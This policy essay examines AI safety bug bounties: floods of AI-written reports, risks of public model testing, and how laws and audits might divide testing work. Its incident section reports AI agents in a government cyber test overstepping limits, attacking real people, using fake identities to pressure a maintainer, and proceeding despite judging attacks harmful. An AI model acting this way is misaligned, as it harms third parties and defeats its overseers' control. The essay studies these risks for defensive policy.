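Every additional report takes staff time to triage. Elastic, a search software company, says its analysts often have to set up a test system to check a claim, and spend most of their time on reports they eventually close without treating them as vulnerabilities. Reports about AI models can take longer, since staff may need hundreds of attempts to reproduce a rare failure.

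Fixing AI flaws is also less rewarding for hunters and companies than fixing software bugs. When a company patches a software bug, the hunter sees the result, the company protects its own business, and both can measure what the bounty achieved. Levermore expected many AI flaws to remain unfixed until a later version of the model. The harm also often falls on people outside the company, so the company has less financial reason to fix the flaws quickly.

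### How AI changed the volume of reports

The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data in billions of devices, ended its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. In *ignore the slop* and other posts on the same blog, its founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes a year of increasingly frequent junk reports written with AI. In March, curl went back to receiving reports through HackerOne, and the junk almost disappeared. By April, almost every report still involved AI, but 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and many others identified ordinary bugs.

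Handling the reports still took a lot of work after their quality improved. False reports take time to dismiss, and true ones take longer because they also need a patch, a public notice and a new release. By late May the project was receiving more than one report a day, about twice the rate of 2025. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time.

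Other programmes still receive mostly bad reports. On 1 October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source software bounty, saying that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* says that submissions to Bugcrowd, a bounty platform whose clients include OpenAI, more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and that most were false or poor.

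Money may explain part of the difference, because a reward attracts people who submit anything an AI tool produces. Curl's experience fits that explanation, but the tools also improved at about the time it stopped paying. Ending payment does not reliably stop low-quality reports. Node.js, a widely used platform for running web applications, lost outside funding for its rewards in the spring. In August, *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), published in a Node.js maintainer's newsletter, Adventures in Nodeland, still described 20 to 40 reports to triage each week, almost all written by AI, and a continuing struggle with false positives.

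Paying for more findings does little for safety if nobody has time to fix them. In the spring, HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund for open-source software that had paid for Node.js's rewards (Privacy Guides, *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty*, 2026). HackerOne said people were finding flaws faster than open-source projects could fix them (quoted in Slashdot, *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*). Companies have the same problem. HackerOne (2026) reports that they resolve critical vulnerabilities 61% faster than two years ago, yet their backlog of valid findings has grown by 131%.

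HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Help Net Security, 2026) that submissions across bounty platforms have grown 2.8 times since January 2025 and valid reports have grown 1.9 times. Staff therefore have about 47% more reports to read for each valid one. This increase may be smaller, because a growing share of reports is still waiting for a decision.

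Figures from the Russian platform Standoff suggest a steeper decline in quality. It received 18,400 reports in the first nine months of 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Kommersant's *Баги от ума*. It accepted 4,700 of them, or about a quarter, compared with about half in the same months of 2025, assuming reports arrived evenly through that year. But confirmed critical and high-severity flaws also rose, from 792 to 1,334, so a programme that stopped accepting outside reports to avoid the invalid ones would have missed hundreds of serious flaws.

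An AI safety bounty with a fixed target can avoid some of the work of checking submissions. Software can test each submitted prompt against a set list of questions and discard the prompts that fail, much as Gray Swan's software judged most entries to its contests. A bounty for unexpected behaviour has no such test, so a long, plausible report about a model's supposed deception could take a specialist days to check.

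### Does automated testing replace the crowd?

AI agents can find real flaws. HackerOne counted more than 560 valid reports from fully autonomous agents in 2025, according to BetaNews' *The rise of the 'bionic hacker'* (2025). HackerOne's *Navigating the AI Wave* nonetheless calls January 2026 the "human-only submission era", which is odd given that count. In curl, three AI tools led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities, even though the project had already checked its code with conventional tools for years.

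AI tools are less reliable at judging what they have found. In May, Stenberg received a scan of curl by Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability, which it rated low severity, and judged three to be false positives and one an ordinary bug. The scan also described about 20 other bugs well. Stenberg had seen AI tools report new examples of familiar kinds of vulnerability, but no new kinds.

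Sprague expects this to move people to harder work, such as finding ways to abuse a company's refund process, which a tool can miss if nobody specifies what the process is supposed to prevent. In a HackerOne survey, 68% of researchers said AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher rewards. Sprague also reports that payouts rose by 26% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, and that it is getting harder to earn money from routine findings. Sprague runs a company that sells access to human hackers, and the survey leaves out people who have stopped hunting for bugs. Still, the rise in payouts suggests that automated tools have not yet made the crowd unnecessary.

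The same shift would make sense for AI models. Developers can use automated attackers such as OpenAI's GPT-Red to repeat and vary known techniques, and save prizes for people who find something the automated attacker missed. But fewer people would qualify, and newcomers would lose the easier findings they now learn from. That would weaken the argument that bounties train future auditors.

### How testing can cause harm

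Levermore worried about three dangers. The first is that a bounty hunter causes real harm by getting a model to do something dangerous. Evaluators used a virtual environment to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself, but a hunter trying to win a prize might run that test on the open internet. Someone testing whether a model can write convincing scam emails might send them to real people.

Another danger is that bounty hunters may share their methods and other people may use them. Software companies reduce this risk by fixing a flaw before announcing it, which is harder to do with a large AI model. Levermore suggests that a serious enough finding could justify shutting off access to the model until the developer has fixed the flaw.

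People who learn to attack AI systems through a bounty might also later use the skill to do harm. Alex Rice of HackerOne told Levermore that, in his experience, this is exceptionally rare in software security, and that criminal groups already train their own recruits. Levermore found this plausible because ethical and criminal hackers use similar techniques and differ mainly in their motives. Levermore suggested that researchers track what happens to the tools that AI bounty hunters develop.

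In response to worries about misuse, Rice argued more broadly that well-resourced people with bad intentions will probably find a model's dangerous flaws anyway, and that a bounty improves the chance that someone well-intentioned finds them first. This is a good argument when the developer can act on the report, for example by blocking a jailbreak. It is weaker when the developer can't fix the flaw, because the bounty then adds to the number of people who know about it. The argument also does little to address accidents, such as a bounty hunter causing the harm the test was meant to prevent by letting a model copy itself onto other people's computers.

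Levermore thought that trialling bounties on the models of 2023 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but was unsure whether bounties would do more good than harm as models became more capable, because successful tests would become more dangerous and the benefit of training new testers would probably shrink. Levermore therefore recommended reviewing each year whether AI progress had made public testing more dangerous and how much access bounty hunters could safely have. If the risk became too high, which Levermore considered possible but unlikely, organisers should stop running bounties.

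Levermore was confident in trials partly because organisers could pause them at the first sign of trouble. That safeguard is less automatic now that OpenAI's biology bounty has no end date and Anthropic accepts reports at any time. Unlike a temporary programme, a permanent one continues unless someone decides that it has become too dangerous.

### A professional test that reached real people

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven AI models. To measure the models' full abilities, it switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and allowed access to the open internet. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

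In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe they could not complete the task within its intended limits, but agents also broke the limits in runs without that mistake.

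AISI's general security monitoring detected the unauthorised activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no system watching the agents as they worked. In its report on the incident, AISI said it was introducing live monitoring and building tighter network controls for these tests, and would no longer grant internet access without a specific justification.

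AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, examined why the model had behaved this way. Researchers replayed the situation and told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express. The model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. An instruction to avoid real targets may therefore fail even if the model appears to understand it.

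Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's own replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Those replays started after the model had already tried and failed at its task, so 83% is not the rate to expect from a fresh test. Other companies' models have also carried out such attacks in simulated tests.

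Another professional evaluator has had the same problem as AISI. All four earlier incidents in which Claude models reached real systems happened in tests built by one outside partner of Anthropic.

These cases are a weak argument against bounties for jailbreaks in an ordinary chat window, where the model can only write an answer and the developer's filters stay on, but a much stronger one against giving hunters an agent with unrestricted internet access and no filters. AISI had security staff who could stop every run within an hour, but a hunter who leaves an agent running at home overnight may not notice until the next day that it has contacted a stranger.

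The agents that hunters use to look for flaws pose the same risk. An agent told to win a bounty might attack a system outside the programme's scope. A safe harbour for good-faith research should therefore require hunters to supervise their agents and limit the agents' access. Hunters could test an agent's behaviour on accounts they own or in a simulated workplace like those in Gray Swan's contests, and stop and report as soon as anything affects a real person.

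### What the remedies give up

| Remedy | What it reduces | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting and invitations | Leaks and deliberate misuse | Variety among testers, and the organiser's time |
| Isolated test environments | Harm to real people and systems | Flaws that appear only on live services |
| Identity checks | Spam from throwaway accounts | Anonymous reporting |
| Reputation scores | Poor reports | Good reports from newcomers |
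| Deposits | Mass submissions | Reports from people who cannot afford to lose the money |
| Automatic closure by AI | Staff time | Unusual findings that the software misjudges |
| Prizes for certain harms only | Cost and disputes about scope | Harms that nobody listed |

Isolating the agents would have prevented AISI's incident, though it would also have made the test less realistic. Vetting the testers would not have helped, because they were trustworthy and the agents acted without instructions. For most bounties, isolation is worth the loss of realism, since organisers can build a convincing imitation of an email account or an online shop. If a flaw depends on how an agent handles the real internet, a developer should probably test for it with its own staff watching.

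Reputation scores filter reports quickly but exclude the people bounties are meant to find. After receiving more than 30 reports in a month, Node.js began to require a minimum score on HackerOne, based on a researcher's earlier reports. According to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, researchers without a score now have to contact its security team through a chat service. They can still report problems this way, but the requirement may deter someone with a single finding.

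Requiring a deposit means people risk money on their own reports. Since October, the developers of Firedancer, software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, have required bug hunters to destroy one unit of Solana's currency for each report they want considered for a reward. Hunters lose this money even if their report is valid but duplicates an earlier one, according to Ng's *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*.

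Suppose submitting a report costs $100 and a successful one earns $5,000. Anyone whose chance of success is below 2% will lose money on average, which should discourage people from submitting hundreds of unchecked AI findings. But if the reward is $250, the minimum in OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, testers need a 40% chance of success to break even. A careful tester who has seen a rare failure, and doesn't know whether the developer will accept it, would do better not to report it. Refunding the fee for honest mistakes would help, but someone would have to decide which mistakes were honest.

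AI can also take over some of the triage. Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes a system that assesses each report for about $2 and agrees with human analysts 85% of the time. Assessing 1,390 reports would cost about $2,800, and the system would disagree with analysts on about 200 of them, though some of those disagreements may be human errors. A safety bounty could reasonably let software close obvious duplicates and have a person read any report that alleges serious harm, because an unfamiliar kind of failure is easy to mistake for nonsense.

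HackerOne now closes some clear-cut reports automatically and requires hunters to verify their identity before they submit to a paid bounty. Its unpaid vulnerability reporting programmes remain open to everyone. The same division seems sensible for AI, since a developer has good reason to know whom it is paying but can learn from a warning no matter who sends it.

Limiting prizes to a few severe harms makes a programme cheaper and easier to judge, but it also encourages bounty hunters to seek the most dangerous answers a model can give. Organisers can sometimes test the same skill on a harmless task. In the US exercise run by Humane Intelligence and NIST, one task was to make an AI television guide reveal spoilers, so a successful attack produced no dangerous information. Such results are weaker evidence of whether a biology filter works, so a developer would still have to test that filter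 with a small, supervised group.

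## Dividing the work among developers, governments, auditors and the public

Testing costs money and can do harm, so it matters which tests a company must arrange, which are optional, and which it should leave to others. The law settles little of this. Illinois is the first US state to require audits of leading AI developers, and no major law or federal proposal appears to let a company run a bounty instead of an audit.

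### What the rules require

| Rule | Status | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary; dates from July 2025 | Evaluation before and after release, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | Became law in 2025 | Not compulsory; companies disclose any they use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Not compulsory; companies disclose how far outsiders took part |
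| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Annual audit from 1 January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | US House bill from July 2026 | Annual audit, plus continuing assessment of the largest developers |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Circulating in Congress in October 2026 | Periodic evaluation |

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out the most detailed duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", for example by helping people carry out biological attacks or large cyberattacks.

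Before releasing such a model, a company that has signed the code must have qualified independent evaluators test it. The company can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, it must give independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and it normally cannot delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

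The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI mentions bug bounties twice. HackerOne had urged the drafters to include them, according to Booth and Woolslayer in *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI*. The code lists bounties among 11 example methods for monitoring a model after release, which companies must consider but need not adopt. It also calls for bounties on publicly accessible network software, though a company may meet the same objective in another way. A safety bounty can therefore help a company meet its monitoring duty, but it does not replace the independent evaluators.

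California's law requires large developers to disclose the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the involvement of any outside evaluators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A company that used none can say so and still comply. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed requiring annual audits starting in 2030, to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left them out. Legislators also removed an annual audit requirement from New York's act when they amended it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

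Developers covered by the Illinois law have until 2028 to prepare for their first audits, Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The auditors will check whether each company follows the safety framework it wrote, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). A company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a writer from the nonprofit Fathom argues for something closer to a crash test of the product.

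The FRONTIER Act would require both kinds of check. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would need an annual audit against its own framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. Under the bill's text, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the verifier would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months, so the company could not tone down the report before officials saw it.

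Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess companies periodically, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both proposals would override state audit rules, so either could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

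Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October. Jay Obernolte, who introduced the FRONTIER Act with Trahan, hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but has not endorsed all of it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that three senators have drafted another bill on catastrophic AI risks.

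### Which questions each group should answer

These rules specify who must be assessed but not how to divide the testing. A workable approach is to give each question to the people best able to answer it.

A developer's staff should test a model for known dangerous behaviors. They can test unfinished versions, run each test thousands of times and fix the problems they find. Before release, they should document their claims about the model and its remaining weaknesses so that auditors have specific claims to check.

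Governments should test for threats that require classified knowledge to assess. A company's biologists may be unable to tell whether an answer would help someone build a weapon, because the relevant facts are secret. The EU code accepts tests that use stand-ins for classified material. A government laboratory could run the test with the classified material and tell the company whether its stand-in gives similar results, without revealing the secret. Officials with security clearance are scarce, so they should leave testing for ordinary jailbreaks to others.

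Auditors should check claims and practices that outsiders cannot verify. If a company says its biology filters cover all traffic, an auditor can list every route to the model, including those for staff and contractors, and sample conversations from each. That check could have caught the gap in Anthropic's filtering of contractors' conversations.

Bounty hunters should look for unforeseen failures in released systems. They are also useful before release when a failure would be especially serious, as in Anthropic's tests of its biology filters. But a company should not release a system just because bounty hunters found no flaws.

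Some overlap in testing is worth paying for. Suppose staff, government testers and bounty hunters would each miss a particular biology jailbreak 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three groups will miss it only 2.7% of the time. If they all rely on the same published techniques, they may miss the same things, and the chance that all three miss the jailbreak could be close to 30%. A developer should therefore choose outside testers partly for how much their methods differ.

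### How audits and bounties can support each other

**Auditors can use risk thresholds as prize criteria.** The EU code requires companies to define measurable levels of risk for weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, including at least one level that the model has not reached. An auditor could offer a prize to anyone who shows that the model has reached that level, as in Levermore's threshold bounty. A winning entry would show that the company had misjudged its model, so it would be more useful than another example of a known weakness. The public description of the prize would have to leave out details that could guide an attacker.

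Bounty records can become audit evidence, so auditors should see every report, including those staff rejected. If 5% of the rejections were wrong, an auditor who rechecked five rejected reports at random would have a 23% chance of finding a mistake, while one who rechecked 60 would have a 95% chance. At two hours each, rechecking 60 reports would take one person three weeks.

Bounty reports are the better source of examples for training filters, while independent evaluations are a fairer check on the result. Anthropic's bounty terms let the company keep and use whatever hunters submit. Under the EU code, companies may not train their models on evaluators' test runs without permission, so the model has not learned from the tests used to check it.

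A serious finding can reopen an audit. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state their assumptions, so that a conclusion lapses if one of them proves false. If an auditor relied on the claim that no known jailbreak defeats the biology filters, a single confirmed jailbreak suspends the conclusion. No one has to agree on a severity score first, which avoids the kind of argument that followed Amazon's report about Fable 5.

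Auditors can check how a company runs its bounty. They should compare the models in the bounty's scope with the models customers use, and regrade a sample of reports without seeing the company's scores. They should also time repairs from when a report arrives until the fix reaches every product. If a company counts only the time until an engineer finishes writing the fix, its repairs will look faster than they are.

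### A jailbreak reported three weeks after release

Suppose a developer, Company A, releases a model on Monday 11 January 2027. Its verifier has found that the model's biology filters stop every known universal jailbreak. Company A has signed the EU code and runs a private biology bounty under an NDA with no end date. Suppose also that the FRONTIER Act's deadlines already apply.

On 1 February a bounty hunter reports a universal jailbreak. Staff try it on the bounty's test questions and get detailed answers to all of them. The report reached staff because the hunter belonged to the programme. An outsider might have received only an automated reply, as Barton-Cooper did from xAI.

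On 2 February the company blocks the technique with a crude filter that also stops many harmless biology questions. Staff search the logs for earlier use of the jailbreak and tell the verifier and government testers about it. No rule clearly requires them to tell either one this soon. The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but the term covers events such as the theft of model weights, actual harm or loss of control. A jailbreak that nobody has exploited probably does not qualify. Under the EU code, the jailbreak could count as a near miss, and the company may then have to update its risk report, but only within a "reasonable" time.

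If Company A stayed silent, the hunter would find it hard to alert anyone else. California's law lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, according to GovBuddy's *SB 53*, and the Illinois Senate Democrats describe a similar channel in their state's law. But the jailbreak may not count as an incident under those provisions either, and describing it could breach the NDA.

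By 4 February government scientists conclude that some of the answers would help a capable attacker. They can tell Company A this without revealing the secret facts behind their conclusion. If the danger is imminent, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce secretary restrict the model, initially for up to 45 days. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to ask a federal judge. If the danger is serious but not imminent, officials could not use these emergency powers. Fathom (2026), which developed the idea of licensed verifiers, wants the bill to give the government ways to make companies fix such problems earlier.

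On 5 February the verifier decides that its earlier finding no longer holds. Under the bill, it would have until 12 February to tell Company A and the Commerce Department. If it used all that time, Company A would have to describe its repairs by 19 February, and the verifier would have another week to judge them. The company's full response would reach the department by 5 March. Without such a law, whether the verifier can warn anyone depends on its contract. If Company A can veto publication, customers may keep relying on a finding that the verifier has abandoned.

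On 8 February, Company A's staff discover that the jailbreak also works on Company B's model, and they choose to warn Company B. The EU code lists a near miss involving a similar model as a reason for a company to reassess its own model, but that helps only if the company hears about the near miss. Because the NDA stopped the hunter from telling Company B on 1 February, Company B's model stayed exposed for at least a week longer than necessary.

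On 16 February Company A replaces the crude filter with one trained on variations of the attack. The hunter tries to break it, and the verifier repeats the original jailbreak and checks that the model once again answers ordinary biology questions. The company pays the reward.

By 15 March, 30 business days have passed since the report, so an independent evaluator who had found the same jailbreak could normally publish the finding under the EU code, unless doing so would materially increase the danger. It is unclear whether a paid bounty hunter counts as an independent evaluator, so the NDA may still prevent the hunter from even saying that the jailbreak existed.

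Company A could remove several of these obstacles by changing its contracts. It could adopt the narrower NDA that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. Its audit contract could require it to forward serious reports within a day and let the auditor withdraw a conclusion publicly. Only legislation can give officials power over a company that refuses to act.

### Objections from supporters of each approach

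Levermore and others who see bounties as a supplement to audits would probably welcome the precise prize criteria. But a private programme like Company A's loses much of the variety that a crowd offers. Developers could keep biology private and let anyone test other subjects, including bias, harmful advice and the behaviour of agents in simulated workplaces. Newcomers could then build a record that qualifies them for the private programme.

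Brundage and colleagues see staffing as the main problem. This scheme would give auditors, who are already few, the extra work of regrading reports and timing repairs. The FRONTIER Act would let verifiers subcontract work to specialists while remaining responsible for it. A verifier could hire a bounty platform this way, but the platform would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the verifier. Those rules could exclude HackerOne, which earns money from developers.

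Developers who want to keep bounties confidential would still receive reports first and control the fixes. They would no longer make the final decision on grading, and more people would know about each jailbreak. The bill would let companies limit that risk during annual audits by requiring auditors to read sensitive material on site and by restricting their notes. A warning to Company B needs only enough examples to build a filter.

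Supporters of independent channels have the strongest complaint, because the auditor arrives after the developer has handled the reports and cannot recheck one that staff never logged. A bounty hunter could address this by computing a short code, or digital fingerprint, from the text of each report and sending it to a clearinghouse. The code reveals nothing useful about the jailbreak, but it can be used later to prove that the report existed when the fingerprint was registered. The auditor could then ask the company for every report with a registered fingerprint.

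### Who should pay

Developers should pay bounty rewards, since they receive the information and make the repairs. Who should pay for audits is a harder question. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both let developers pay assessors as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but assessors would still have an incentive to please a repeat client. The EU code goes further and requires independent evaluators not to depend financially on the developer.

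The FRONTIER Act contains part of an alternative, because it would require large developers to register each year and pay fees that cover the register's running costs. Congress could extend those fees to pay for audits and a clearinghouse. It could also let officials assign auditors to companies, as in the Indian pollution experiment. The bill already provides for an annual report to Congress on whether verifiers are independent of the industry, which could show whether such changes are needed.

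### Whether bounties should be compulsory

A company could easily satisfy a legal duty to run a bounty without learning much, for example by offering $250 for one narrow type of flaw in an old model and leaving the reports unread. A duty to accept and answer reports is a better minimum. It costs less, and it helps people who want to warn a company and do not need payment. CISA already takes this approach in its rules for US federal agencies.

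The largest developers could reasonably be required to do more. The EU code's approach to network security would suit them. A company would run a bounty or show that another method achieves the same objective, and an auditor could judge whether the alternative was good enough. This option would give a developer that cannot yet keep up with the reports it receives time to hire staff before paying for more reports.

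### Flaws that several companies share

When several companies' models share a flaw, each company has to repair its own model, but nobody clearly has the job of finding out who else is affected. One company might warn a single competitor and overlook five others. A coordinator such as CERT/CC or the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose should keep the list of affected companies and set a common publication date. Otherwise the first company to finish its repair could publish the flaw while the others were still exposed.

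Payment is also unsettled. In the example, Company A pays the hunter and Company B gets the warning for free. If Company B ran its own bounty, it might refuse to pay because the report came through a competitor. A shared fund could pay a basic reward plus a bonus for each additional company affected, which would encourage hunters to look for attacks that work on many companies' systems. These are often the most urgent. Hunters would need a safe harbour from every participating company.

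### Models that nobody can recall

The EU code lists withdrawal and recall among the steps a company may have to take when a model's risks are unacceptable. Neither works for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, so an attacker may not need a jailbreak. A bounty that pays for jailbreaks after release would therefore reveal little about how dangerous an open-weight model is.

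Most of the testing has to happen before the developer publishes the weights. The code suggests holding them back at first. Meanwhile, the developer could offer the model only through its own servers and let a small group of vetted bounty hunters retrain a copy under supervision. Government testers could examine the same copy for dangerous knowledge. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a substantial modification includes publishing a model's weights if doing so calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, so the developer might have to report on that risk again when it publishes them.

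Bounty hunters can still help after release by finding abilities that earlier testers missed. Companies that host the model can then add filters, the developer can change the next version, and governments can prepare for the misuse that remains possible. None of this removes the ability from existing copies, and people may later find better ways to bring it out. Before release, an auditor therefore has to judge whether the model would be acceptable with every safeguard removed, and leave a wide margin for error.
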